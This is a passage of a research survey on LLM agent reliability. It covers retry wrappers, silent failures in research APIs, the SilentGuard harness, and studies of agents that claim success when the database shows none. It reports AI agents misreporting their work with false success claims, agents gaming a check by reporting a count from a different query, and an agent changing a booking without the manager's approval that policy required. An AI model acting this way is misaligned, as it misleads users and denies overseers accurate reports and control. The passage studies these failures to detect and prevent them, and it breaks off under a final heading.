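One proposed remedy is to make the harness check whether an action has already happened before repeating it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built this check into a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and looks up the result. If the action has happened, it reports success. If not, it repeats the request with the same key. If the lookup is inconclusive, it waits and checks again until it runs out of attempts.

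The check has to cover the content of the result as well as its existence. For example, an invoice row may exist but lack the amount, and a check for the row alone would pass this half-finished work. Someone therefore has to write a check suited to each kind of action.

In a simulated task where the agent activated a customer account and sent a welcome message, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% of runs to 20% at the highest fault level. Task success rose from 64% to 100%. But the baseline was very weak, because the researchers had told the unprotected agent to retry without checking and not to use keys. They tested only two tasks and one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite.

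Li tried a similar wrapper in Limbo, and it made almost no difference to frontier models, which already checked before retrying. For the weakest of the four models tested, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, it raised the share of episodes with exactly one execution from 59% to 62%. A fuller version also attached keys where possible, allowed for display delays and blocked repeats that it couldn't verify, and it raised that share to 76%.

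The fuller version raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on late commits from 50% to 71%. The model was told that the wrapper would check before any identical retry, and it then asked the operator less often and relied on the check. But the wrapper couldn't detect requests in flight either. A harness that adds a safety check should therefore avoid implying to the model that the check covers everything.

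Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. The comparison covered a single task, so the difference may be chance, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence because each retry creates another opportunity for a duplicate.

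### Acting only when every possibility is safe

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter approach in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. Their software keeps a list of every state the services could be in, given the evidence so far. It blocks an action that could cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of those states, even an unlikely one. It confirms that a task is complete only if the goal is met in all of them and no request still in flight could undo it.

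After a refund times out, for example, the list might contain "never ran", "ran" and "still in flight". The software would block a second refund without a key, but it would allow a status query, an unrelated email or a second refund with a valid key. The agent can therefore continue with other work while the refund's result remains uncertain. If the query showed that the refund had ended without taking effect, the software would drop "ran" and "still in flight" from the list and allow a new attempt.

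Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested two small models under this protection. The models received either the evidence alone or the evidence and a next step recommended by a planning program. The software could confirm safe completion in 30 of 58 cases with the recommendations and in 9 without them. The models also proposed fewer unsafe actions with the recommendations, 123 instead of 317, and the software blocked them all.

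The planning may not be necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planner safely completed 28 of 37 cases, and so did simple rules such as checking and waiting before a retry. The planner took 9.5 seconds in total to choose actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for one set of rules. Zhu, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether advice from those rules would help the models just as much.

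The method also relies on a complete list of each service's possible outcomes, including how long a request could stay in flight and what could happen to later attempts. The researchers supplied this list, but a real company rarely has one for an outside payment service. If the list omits a late commit and one occurs, the software may approve a retry that creates a duplicate.

An uncertain outcome can also affect other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) considers a case where agents share a spending limit and one agent's purchase times out. If the system releases the money reserved for that purchase, another agent may spend it even though the first purchase went through. If the system keeps the money reserved indefinitely, it may block useful work. The agents therefore need a shared record of the unresolved purchase and a way to check its outcome with the seller.

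## Incomplete results from real services: the ToolUniverse audit and SilentGuard

Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for silent failures in services that scientists already use, whereas researchers caused the faults themselves in the experiments on partial data and retries. An audit of scientific databases found results with missing records, fields and labels, and most of the losses happened before the data reached the agent. A second study found that 11 of 15 public research services answered at least one slightly wrong request with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Simple arithmetic can expose many of these errors, but agents often report a number even after a warning that it failed a check. Having the harness withhold the number is more reliable, but the user then often gets no answer.

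### How the audit worked

ToolUniverse is a platform that gives AI agents access to scientific tools, many of them public databases. It had more than 2,700 tools by July 2026, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues report in *ToolUniverse* (2025). A small program called a wrapper turns an agent's call into a request to the database's API (the interface a service offers to other programs) and returns the reply. People mostly use the database's website, which may offer more than the API does.

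Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited this chain. They count a silent failure when three things are true:

1. The tool call appears to succeed.
2. The result is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise inadequate for the task.
3. The user or agent doesn't get adequate notice of the problem.

Under this definition, an API can work exactly as its developers intended and still fail silently, because the result doesn't suit the question.

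The auditors drew 63 databases and similar resources at random. An AI agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each and listed possible failures. A second agent, running on the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, then received requests designed to trigger those failures, with no hint that anything might be missing. Two of the auditors repeated the tests by hand for 15 of the resources, and the published results cover only those 15.

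The auditors confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases (46%), with failures in all 15 resources. Every test targeted a suspected problem, so 46% isn't ToolUniverse's overall failure rate. The choice of resources may also have raised the figure. The paper says in one place that they were randomly selected, and in another that they were selected because they had documented problems to investigate.

### When 1,000 records become "the records"

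In the audit's introductory example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent describes those 1,000 as "the records". Suppose the records are patient samples, and 150 of the 1,000 the agent received come from children.

| The agent's claim | Do the 1,000 records support it? |
|---|---|
| The database has samples from children. | Yes. |
| 150 samples come from children. | No. The true number could be anything from 150 to 9,150. |
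| 15% of the samples come from children. | Only if the first 1,000 are typical. They may not be if the database sorts by date. |
| No sample comes from a newborn. | No. There could be some among the other 9,000. |

Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification, because a fairly harmless limit at the API becomes a false claim in the agent's answer. The agent is to blame only if the response showed that records were missing, for instance by including the total of 10,000 or a link to the next page. Otherwise, its only clue was the suspiciously round count of exactly 1,000 records.

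The audit found a real case of incomplete results with the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. The archive has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000, less than 2% of them.

The wording of a result can make this worse. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 documents. Its search tool fetched at most ten documents and began its output with "Found 10 document(s)", which looks like the total number of matches.

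Agents seldom ask for the rest of an oversized result. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) found no case in its production logs where an agent requested the second part. Some agents narrow their search instead. *TurnCost* (2026) analysed coding-agent runs and found that the next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time when the notice that a result had been cut came with guidance, and 44.0% when it didn't. A narrower search is often sensible, but it can't answer a question about all 10,000 records.

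### Which layer lost the information

Of the 91 failures, the auditors traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. The other 14 were failures of the database itself, failures of the agent, and cases they couldn't attribute.

| Layer | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Database | ChIP-Atlas, which covers proteins that bind to DNA, files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3. |
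| API | Expression Atlas returns gene activity values without their unit. |
| Wrapper | The API of BV-BRC, a database of microbes, returns quality scores for each genome, but the wrapper drops them. |
| Agent | The agent read a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count. The score is −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures statistical significance, so 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰. |

An investigator can find where information disappeared by comparing the website, the raw API response, the wrapper's output and the agent's answer. The agent's transcript usually contains only the last two. If a genome's quality score is missing, the transcript looks the same whether the API never sent it or the wrapper removed it.

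The exact split between layers is uncertain. The audit lists one missing feature of KEGG, a database of biological pathways, under both the API and the wrapper. In another case, it classes a field that the wrapper left out as an error in the agent's interpretation. The method also skews the split, because comparing documentation reveals missing features more readily than an agent's misreadings. But so many failures arose in the API or wrapper that a few corrections wouldn't change the overall pattern.

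The audit's chain also leaves out the harness, which can lose data even when the API and the wrapper work perfectly. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* describes a deployed agent whose harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of long results. Among the shortened results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but another reached it in only 4.7% because that field came later in the text.

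### Requests that a service partly ignores

Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs by sending each a correct query and then some queries with plausible mistakes. They counted how many APIs returned a success code but ignored part of the request or sent fewer records than requested.

| Mistake in the request | APIs that failed silently |
|---|---|
| A filter with the wrong name | 10 of 15 |
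| More records per page than the API allows | 6 of 14 |
| A typo in a filter's value | 3 of 14 |

An ignored filter led ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, to return a count of 2,921,148 instead of the correct 4,225.

Commercial services have similar problems. *SilentProbe* describes a search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The correct query found 28,417 people. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned zero. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the size filter. All of these responses had a success code.

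The best predictor of a silent failure was how the service published its rules. When a parameter's rules were machine-readable, all 111 malformed values led to an explicit error, but when the rules existed only as prose, 44 of 61 malformed values failed silently. A validator in front of the services produced 110 of the 111 errors, so machine-readable rules helped mainly because software could check a request before the service received it. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs this validator.

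For one parameter, the description gave a single example of an accepted value, and models chose a value that failed in 88 of 88 attempts. When the researchers listed the accepted values in machine-readable form, these failures fell to 0 of 89.

### Checking a count with two more queries

Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, which extends the harness to check tool results against invariants. An invariant is a relation that correct results must satisfy, so the harness can detect some wrong results without having the correct result to compare against.

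Suppose a catalog contains 400 samples. Of these, 120 come from tumours, and 90 of the tumour samples passed quality control. The agent asks how many tumour samples passed. The harness then sends two queries of its own, one for tumour samples that didn't pass and one for all tumour samples. If N is the count that the API returns, a correct API must satisfy

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour).

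| What the API does | Passed | Not passed | All tumour samples | Do the first two add up to the third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 90 | 30 | 120 | Yes |
| Ignores the quality filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No, they make 240 |
| Never reports more than 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 | No, they make 80 |

This check would miss an error in the tumour filter. If the API ignored that filter and 300 of all 400 samples had passed, the counts would still add up (300 + 100 = 400) and the harness would report no error. The harness therefore repeats the check for every condition in the query, which takes two extra queries per condition.

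The harness can check other invariants for other requests. Every record in a filtered list should match the filter, no record should appear twice, and the length of the list should equal the reported total. The last check would catch the result with only 1,000 of 10,000 records if the API reported the true total. The harness can also reject any parameter that isn't on the API's published list, or change a filter's value to see whether the number of records changes.

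When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the same request and releases the new result if it passes. If the second result also fails, the harness removes the count and tells the agent not to guess. The agent can try a different query or answer that it can't determine the count. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects the answer up to twice, then gives the "can't determine" answer itself.

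SilentGuard treats less certain checks more leniently. Some rules come only from past results, for example that a price has always been positive. If such a rule fails a second time, the harness shows the result with a warning, unless the rule has held in at least 98 clean examples. No rule in the experiments had that many, so these checks led only to warnings.

### Why a warning wasn't enough

Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 36 counting tasks like the one above, with six types of silent fault. The catalog returned only a count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. The fault recurred on every call.

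In an early version, the harness checked only the last condition and attached a plain warning if the check failed. Agents still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. The full check, which covers every condition, didn't make warnings work better.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
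| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed "can't determine" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The agents took some notice of the warning. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 in runs without a fault and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The benchmark still counts those answers as wrong, but a user who read one would know that the number was doubtful.

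The tasks probably encouraged this behaviour, because they told the agent to return a number in a fixed format. Explicit permission to answer "can't determine" prevented most of the wrong answers when the check was present, but did almost nothing without it (73.3% wrong). Many agents could therefore act on the warning once they had an acceptable alternative.

Enforcement also depends on good evidence. In a separate experiment, a language model judged each result. When the harness blocked whatever the judge rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong if the judge was given only the request and the response, compared with 6.1% if it was also given the extra queries.

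More capable models also accepted the false counts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong answers in 59% to 89% of runs with a fault and no guard, and Sol had the highest rate. A warning reduced Sol's rate to 11.3%, but Terra's was still 53.9% and Luna's 63.2%. With SilentGuard, all three rates were at most 1.4%.

Removing the count that failed verification also mattered. In a variant where the harness left that count visible but accepted only verified ones, the GPT-5.6 models were wrong in 33.9% of runs. Among the open-weight models, about half of the wrong answers in this variant came from agents that kept trying new queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though it answered a different question.

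### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. With a fault present, 95.8% of runs ended without a count, and the share with a correct answer fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Per 100 runs, it prevented about 72 wrong answers but lost 14 correct ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good (14 ÷ 72 ≈ 0.19).

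False alarms probably caused most of the lost correct answers. One of the six faults made the API ignore the word "not". The agents' queries rarely needed that word, so their counts were usually right. But the harness's check does need it, so the check failed and the harness withheld correct counts.

The count check raised no false alarms when the API worked, and it held on all 25 queries tested on live services. But it assumes that the API counts every record as either meeting a condition or not meeting it. If 90 tumour samples passed quality control, 20 failed and 10 have no recorded result, an API may leave those 10 out of both groups. The harness would then add 90 and 20, get 110 instead of 120, and reject a correct count. Totals that are estimated, or that change between queries, can cause the same problem.

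The checks don't require extra calls to a language model. Runs with a fault took an average of 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. The harness could save some queries by stopping at the first failed check.

Agents can often recover when the harness identifies what to fix. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name wrong. Without a guard, 89.8% of answers were wrong and 3.5% correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% correct. Rejecting parameters that weren't on the API's published list worked as well, because the rejection included the permitted names. Developers may therefore not need the arithmetic for the most common silent fault in the 15 APIs.

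The simpler parameter check can't detect a bad value under a valid parameter name. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with that check alone. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

Dip and colleagues also let the harness work out a replacement count by another route. This gave a correct answer in 57.3% of runs with the original faults. But on six new types of fault, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which a user couldn't have told apart from correct ones.

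### Errors that pass every check

An invariant can't catch an error that is consistent with itself. For example, an API might treat a request for "batch_1" as a request for everything that begins with "batch_1", including "batch_10". If 60 of the 400 samples match, the API will report 340 for "not batch_1", and the two counts will add up to 400. The researchers also built an API that adjusted its answers to satisfy the check, and SilentGuard caught only 2.8% of its false counts. Detecting such errors requires an independent source. On the six new fault types, which included some that no count check could detect, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

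An invariant also cannot show whether the agent's query matched the user's request. Dip and colleagues re-examined 60 wrong answers that had got past SilentGuard on the real APIs. The count check would have caught 8 of them. In 14, the agent had dropped one of the user's two conditions, and in the other 38 it had written a different but internally consistent query.

*SilentProbe* found a similar error with a car search service that accepted "used", "new" and "cpo" (certified pre-owned) as conditions but documented only the first two. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models requested "used" in all 23 cases and received plausible but wrong listings.

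These checks therefore help to separate a failed action from a wrong decision, but only when they fail. A failed exact check shows that the service mishandled a query, usually the agent's own. If a check passes, the agent may still have asked the wrong question, or the service may have given a consistently wrong answer.

### Offering the agent another tool

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, August 2026) proposes a gentler approach that warns the agent about a suspect result but lets it decide what to do. The monitor learns rules from clean runs, such as which currencies a tool returns, or that the flight number in a result should match the one in the request. If a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, along with a notice that names the problem and lists tools that could do the same step.

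They tested this on ToolMaze, the benchmark of multi-step tasks that Zhu, Ma and colleagues used to study silent faults. Across four models, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. After a notice, agents switched to one of the listed tools 48.6% of the time.

The list of tools seems to have produced the improvement. In a follow-up, the researchers attached a general warning to every result, with or without the list.

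| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 of 114 |
| A warning without a list of tools | 30 of 114 |
| A warning with a list of tools | 43 of 114 |

This fits the SilentGuard results, where a warning alone also had little effect. When Dip and colleagues added recovery tools to their own warning, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, compared with 1.7% when they withheld the count.

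Panthi and Abdelfattah kept their monitor's notices optional so that an agent can still use a result the monitor wrongly flags. Mistaken notices can still do harm, though, and the monitor issued 16 of them in 114 runs without a fault. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it, so the total number of successes didn't change.

Learned rules are also poor at detecting missing data. In 16 tests with truncated results, the monitor detected no truncation. On SilentGuard's counting tasks, it issued a notice in only 3.5% of runs with a fault, and 72.2% of answers were wrong. Blocking the flagged results reduced wrong answers only to 70.9%, because the monitor had flagged so few. The comparison therefore shows the value of better evidence more than that of enforcement.

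Withholding a result and warning the agent about it suit different situations. In the counting tasks, the harness could prove that something was wrong and the agent seldom had another way to get the right number, so withholding prevented many errors with little downside. ToolMaze offers substitute tools but no exact invariants. When Dip and colleagues withheld results there based on learned rules, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% when they received only a warning.

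## Agents that report success when the database shows none

When an agent claims to have changed a booking or paid a refund, an investigator can check the claim against the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this for 11,755 runs. In airline and retail customer service, nearly half of the failed runs ended with a claim of success. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting these false successes. Simple text classifiers did better but still raised many false alarms. Comparing the claim with the database shows that a run failed, but not whether the agent chose the wrong action or failed to carry out the right one.

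### How Advani labelled the runs

Most of the runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. At the end of each run, a program compares the system's state with the state the task requires. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models from the benchmark's public leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed.

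Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. A run with only a claim was a false success, and one with only an admission was an honest failure. Runs with both or neither were ambiguous.

This method is crude and would, for example, count "Your request has been declined" as a claim of success. But a person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, so such mistakes are probably uncommon. The review left out the ambiguous runs.

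The other 1,879 runs came from AppWorld, where agents do personal tasks such as shopping, sending payments and managing playlists. These agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish, so Advani could compare that field with the benchmark's test results without interpreting any prose. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, and Advani excluded them.

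### How common false success was

| tau2-bench domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In AppWorld, 75.8% of the failed runs with a status were false successes. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2023 and 2024, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents. It also leaves out 1,042 runs, from the two designs that Advani kept, in which the agent stopped without writing a status. If those runs also failed, counting them lowers the share of false successes to about 49%, close to the airline and retail figures.

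All these percentages are shares of failures. For a user who has just read "your refund has been processed", the more useful figure is the share of success claims that are false. In tau2-bench, that share is about 7%, assuming that every successful run also ended with a claim of success. For the two AppWorld designs, it is 71% (1,425 of 2,014 claims). The AppWorld agents are older and failed far more often, so their claims deserved much less trust.

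The rate also varied between models. In tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. This shows that reasoning doesn't reliably prevent false success, though one model isn't enough to show that reasoning makes it more likely.

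### Whether a customer who can check prevents false success

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data is working again, the customer will check the phone and say that it isn't, so the agent has to keep trying or admit that it failed. This would explain why telecom had so few false successes and so many failures that the agent admitted. A shop's customer usually can't see the refund record, so they have no reason to object.

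However, the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Telecom agents troubleshoot devices, while agents in the other two domains handle bookings, orders and refunds. Telecom agents also failed in only 11% of runs, half the rate of the others. The phrase list, which contains many expressions about refunds and bookings, may miss a claim such as "Your data should work now".

Missed phrases probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline's 45%. But only one domain had a second observer, with 15 false successes, and Advani presents the observer's effect as a hypothesis. A proper test would run the same tasks twice and change only whether the customer can see the system's state.

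### Why language models judged the runs badly

Companies often monitor agents with a judge, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench with five prompts and measured their AUROC. Here, that is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. No judge scored above 0.65, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

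Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of success. Three judges gave much lower failure scores to runs with phrases such as "has been processed" than to runs where the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. Four of the five judges also scored higher when the closing message was removed. But the best score without it was still only 0.64, so confident closing words can't be the whole problem.

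Lack of information doesn't fully explain it either. Advani gave three judges the benchmark's own description of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken, and the best of them scored 0.63. All five judges are now old (including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and a newer model might make better use of that description. None of the five could query the database, and extra queries made a large difference to the judge in Dip and colleagues' counting tasks.

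The judges seemed to do even worse on AppWorld, where they saw only the sequence of calls and the best score was 0.54. Advani suggests they treated long, complex sequences as a sign of success. This test is much less convincing, because the judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and all 200 runs had failed. Half were false successes and half were honest failures. A judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

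### What simple classifiers learned

Advani also trained classifiers on labelled runs. The simplest counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and adds up the evidence for each label. It scored 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks that weren't in the training data. A version based on decision trees scored about 0.83, as did a small neural network.

Suppose a company has 1,000 runs that look complete, of which 70 are false successes. Judging by Advani's results, if the decision-tree classifier flagged 100 runs for human review, about 50 of them would be false successes, and the other 20 false successes would go unnoticed. The best judge found only 13% of false successes when it flagged the same share of runs, and it took about four seconds per run, compared with about a millisecond for the classifier.

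The classifier is therefore useful for deciding which runs to check first. But it learns which words tend to accompany failure, and those words differ between domains. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's score rose to 0.83.

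Some of the classifier's apparent skill may also come from how the examples were labelled. Every false success contained a phrase from Advani's list, but a real success didn't have to. The classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising those phrases, and its two strongest clues were "has been" and "successfully". It did almost as well when Advani removed its 30 strongest clues, or the whole closing message. But those checks used tasks that also appeared in the training data, so the classifier may have recognised tasks that agents often fail. A stricter test would compare false successes only with real successes that contain the same kind of claim.

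In a small experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. This made all 50 false successes by Advani's definition, but the classifier detected only 10.

For AppWorld, the classifiers used the sequence of calls and scored up to 0.95 at separating failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure. The runs that claimed success typically repeated reads, such as listing payments several times before declaring the task complete. Those that admitted failure typically made repeated attempts to place an order. However, the status field already shows whether a run claimed success. A company needs to know which of those claims are false, and Advani didn't test that on AppWorld.

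Classifiers of this kind don't check the state of the system. Two runs with the same text and calls get the same score, even if the payment service later rejects the refund in one of them.

### ThinkingBox: grading the records

A more direct method is to ignore what the agent wrote and inspect the records. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using ThinkingBox, a test environment built at Microsoft. They wrote 507 tasks for five fictional businesses, including a hotel company and a car insurer, and had 18 models attempt each task 20 times. Kundu (2026) explains in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, on Microsoft's page on the AI platform Hugging Face, that the test grades the records an agent leaves behind and measures whether it can repeat a success 20 times.

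In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room away from the elevators. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request. But the booking's field for special requests is still empty, which the guest would find out at check-in.

Each run starts from a fresh copy of the same records, so earlier runs can't affect the result. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. At the end, a program compares the whole database with the expected one. In the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. The agent can make its calls in any order, but an extra or missing change counts as a failure. The check would therefore catch duplicated actions that the agent reported as successes, which were common in the Limbo experiments.

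Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate in the study, 66.5%. It passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, 160 on some, and 106 on none. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 passed 68 tasks every time, 408 sometimes, and 31 never. As in Kraishan's experiments, one successful rerun is therefore weak evidence of why an earlier run failed.

Li and colleagues then checked 79,853 failed runs by 12 models for ordinary signs of completion, to see how many of the failures would have been visible without the database.

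| Signs of completion | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent signalled that it was done and asked no further question. | 84.9% |
| It had also made at least one call that can change records. | 80.9% |
| Its last tool result also contained no explicit error. | 67.2% |

A monitor that relied on all three signs would have passed two thirds of the failed runs. That share isn't the rate of false success, because an agent that truthfully wrote "I can't approve this, so I've opened a ticket" could also show all three signs. The database differed from the expected one in 99% of the failed runs. A field had the wrong value in 78%, the agent had made an extra change in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%.

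Many of these runs did contain a visible error, but it came before the last tool result. Li and colleagues gave each failed run one main label, and on average 79.9% of a model's failures were labelled "tool usage", meaning that the agent met an error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup and didn't recover from it. For example, an agent might fail to change a booking but then close the support ticket, so its last result looks fine. A monitor that checked every result would have more evidence, but it would raise many false alarms if it treated every error as a failure. Claude Opus 5 met an average of 1.7 tool errors per run and still succeeded two thirds of the time.

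### True reports of wrong actions

A mismatch with the expected database can mean that the agent's report was false, or that the report was true and the action was wrong. The published ThinkingBox runs include examples of both.

| Request | What the agent told the user | Was it true? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel guest wants a quiet room. | It had added the request. | No | The booking never changed. |
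| An employee wants permission to edit data in an internal system. | It had updated the access. | No | The system rejected the call, and the agent didn't fix the problem. |
| An insurance customer wants more time to pay $210. | It had granted an extension. | Yes | The customer had already used both of the extensions that the policy allows. |
| A traveller wants to switch from a suite to a deluxe room. | It had made the change. | Yes | The agent needed a manager's approval first. |

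The room switch example comes from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. The model Qwen3.8-27B switched the room without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money and closed the ticket. The decision to take these actions was wrong, even though they all succeeded.

Advani's labels can't separate these cases, because they combine the wording of the message with the result of the whole task. The insurance agent's message doesn't admit failure, and it contains the words "has been" in a sentence about verifying the customer's identity. Advani's phrase list would class the run as a false success, even though the agent had granted the extension. The agent that failed to change the employee's access wrote "I've updated your access accordingly", which matches neither set of phrases, so that run would count as ambiguous even though its claim was false.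 The human review doesn't settle this problem, because the reviewer classified how the agent closed the conversation, and an agent can confidently report a completed action that it shouldn't have taken.

It would be better to compare the message with the records to check whether the report was true, and separately compare the records with what the policy required to check whether the outcome was right. In the insurance case, the report was true but the outcome was wrong, which points to a wrong decision. In the quiet-room case, the report was false and the outcome was wrong, so the next step is to find out whether the agent ever tried to update the booking. A company can often automate the first comparison by reading the records back, as long as it allows for records that appear late. The second comparison is harder because a real company has no prepared copy of the correct database.

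Even the label "tool usage" doesn't mean that a tool was at fault. Daniel, the employee in the access case, could already read the data. When the agent requested the higher level of access, the system correctly refused and explained that he already had access to the application. The agent should have removed the old permission, granted the new one and recorded the change in a ticket. It made at least two bad decisions, because it didn't act on the error and it told Daniel that the change had gone through. Li and colleagues also apply this label before the others, so a run with an unresolved tool error gets it even if the agent went on to break a policy. They describe their categories as observable diagnostics, not unique causal explanations.

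Some failures start outside the agent. Li and colleagues had language models check 19,390 replies from the simulated user, and the models flagged 6.3% for claims that the task didn't support. People who reviewed a sample often disagreed with those flags, so the true rate may be lower. An agent that acts on a false detail from the user may make a reasonable decision and still leave the wrong records in the database.

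System faults can also count against the agent. Li and colleagues score a run as unsuccessful if the model's service or the test software breaks down. According to Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the documentation for a separate version of the test, that version reports such faults separately and never counts them as agent failures. A run with such a fault could therefore lower an agent's score in one version but not in the other.

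### Training on the end state

A check that only detects failure can still help improve an agent, because training can reward successful attempts without identifying why the others failed. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B by having it attempt each practice task eight times and reinforcing the attempts that left the correct records in the database. The practice tasks came from different business domains than the benchmark, with different tools and policies. The number of benchmark tasks that the model passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, and its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. In the task with the suite, it no longer changed the booking or the payments in any of 20 attempts.

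These results don't show whether the model's reports became more truthful. In 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, the program doesn't check the agent's closing message, so an agent can leave the right records, tell the user something false and still pass. Microsoft points out that this kind of reward covers only what the checks require. A company that wants both honest reports and correct records would have to check the message too.

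## Finding the step that caused a failed run: the Who&amp;When benchmark

Fixing a failure requires knowing where it began, and reading a long log by hand is slow. In May 2025 Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed automated failure attribution, in which a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. On their benchmark, Who&When, the best methods of 2026 find the labeled step in about half of the runs, up from about a fifth. However, the labels have no category for a tool that silently returned a wrong value, and experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure.

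### The decisive error

Who&When contains logs of 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together. One agent might plan, another browse the web and a third write code. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and people designed the team for the other 58. Those 58 are harder to diagnose because they average 29 steps, compared with 9 for the rest. Experts read each log and marked one agent and one step as responsible for the failure.

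The step they looked for is called the decisive error, which *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose one agent misreads a price of $48 as $84 in step 4, a second multiplies it by three in step 7, and a third reports the total in step 9. Correcting any of these steps would make the run succeed, but step 4 is the decisive error because it comes first.

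Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model to find it:

- **All at once:** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** The model reads the log from the start and decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** The model chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. A log of 32 steps takes five choices.

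The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs, but finding the step was much harder. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the original results for finding the step as 25.5% for the algorithm's teams and 8.8% for the hand-designed team. They also calculated scores for guessing without reading the logs. Always naming the first step is right in 16% of runs by the algorithm's teams, and always naming the last step is right in 12% of runs by the hand-designed team, which beats the original 8.8%.

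### Results in 2026

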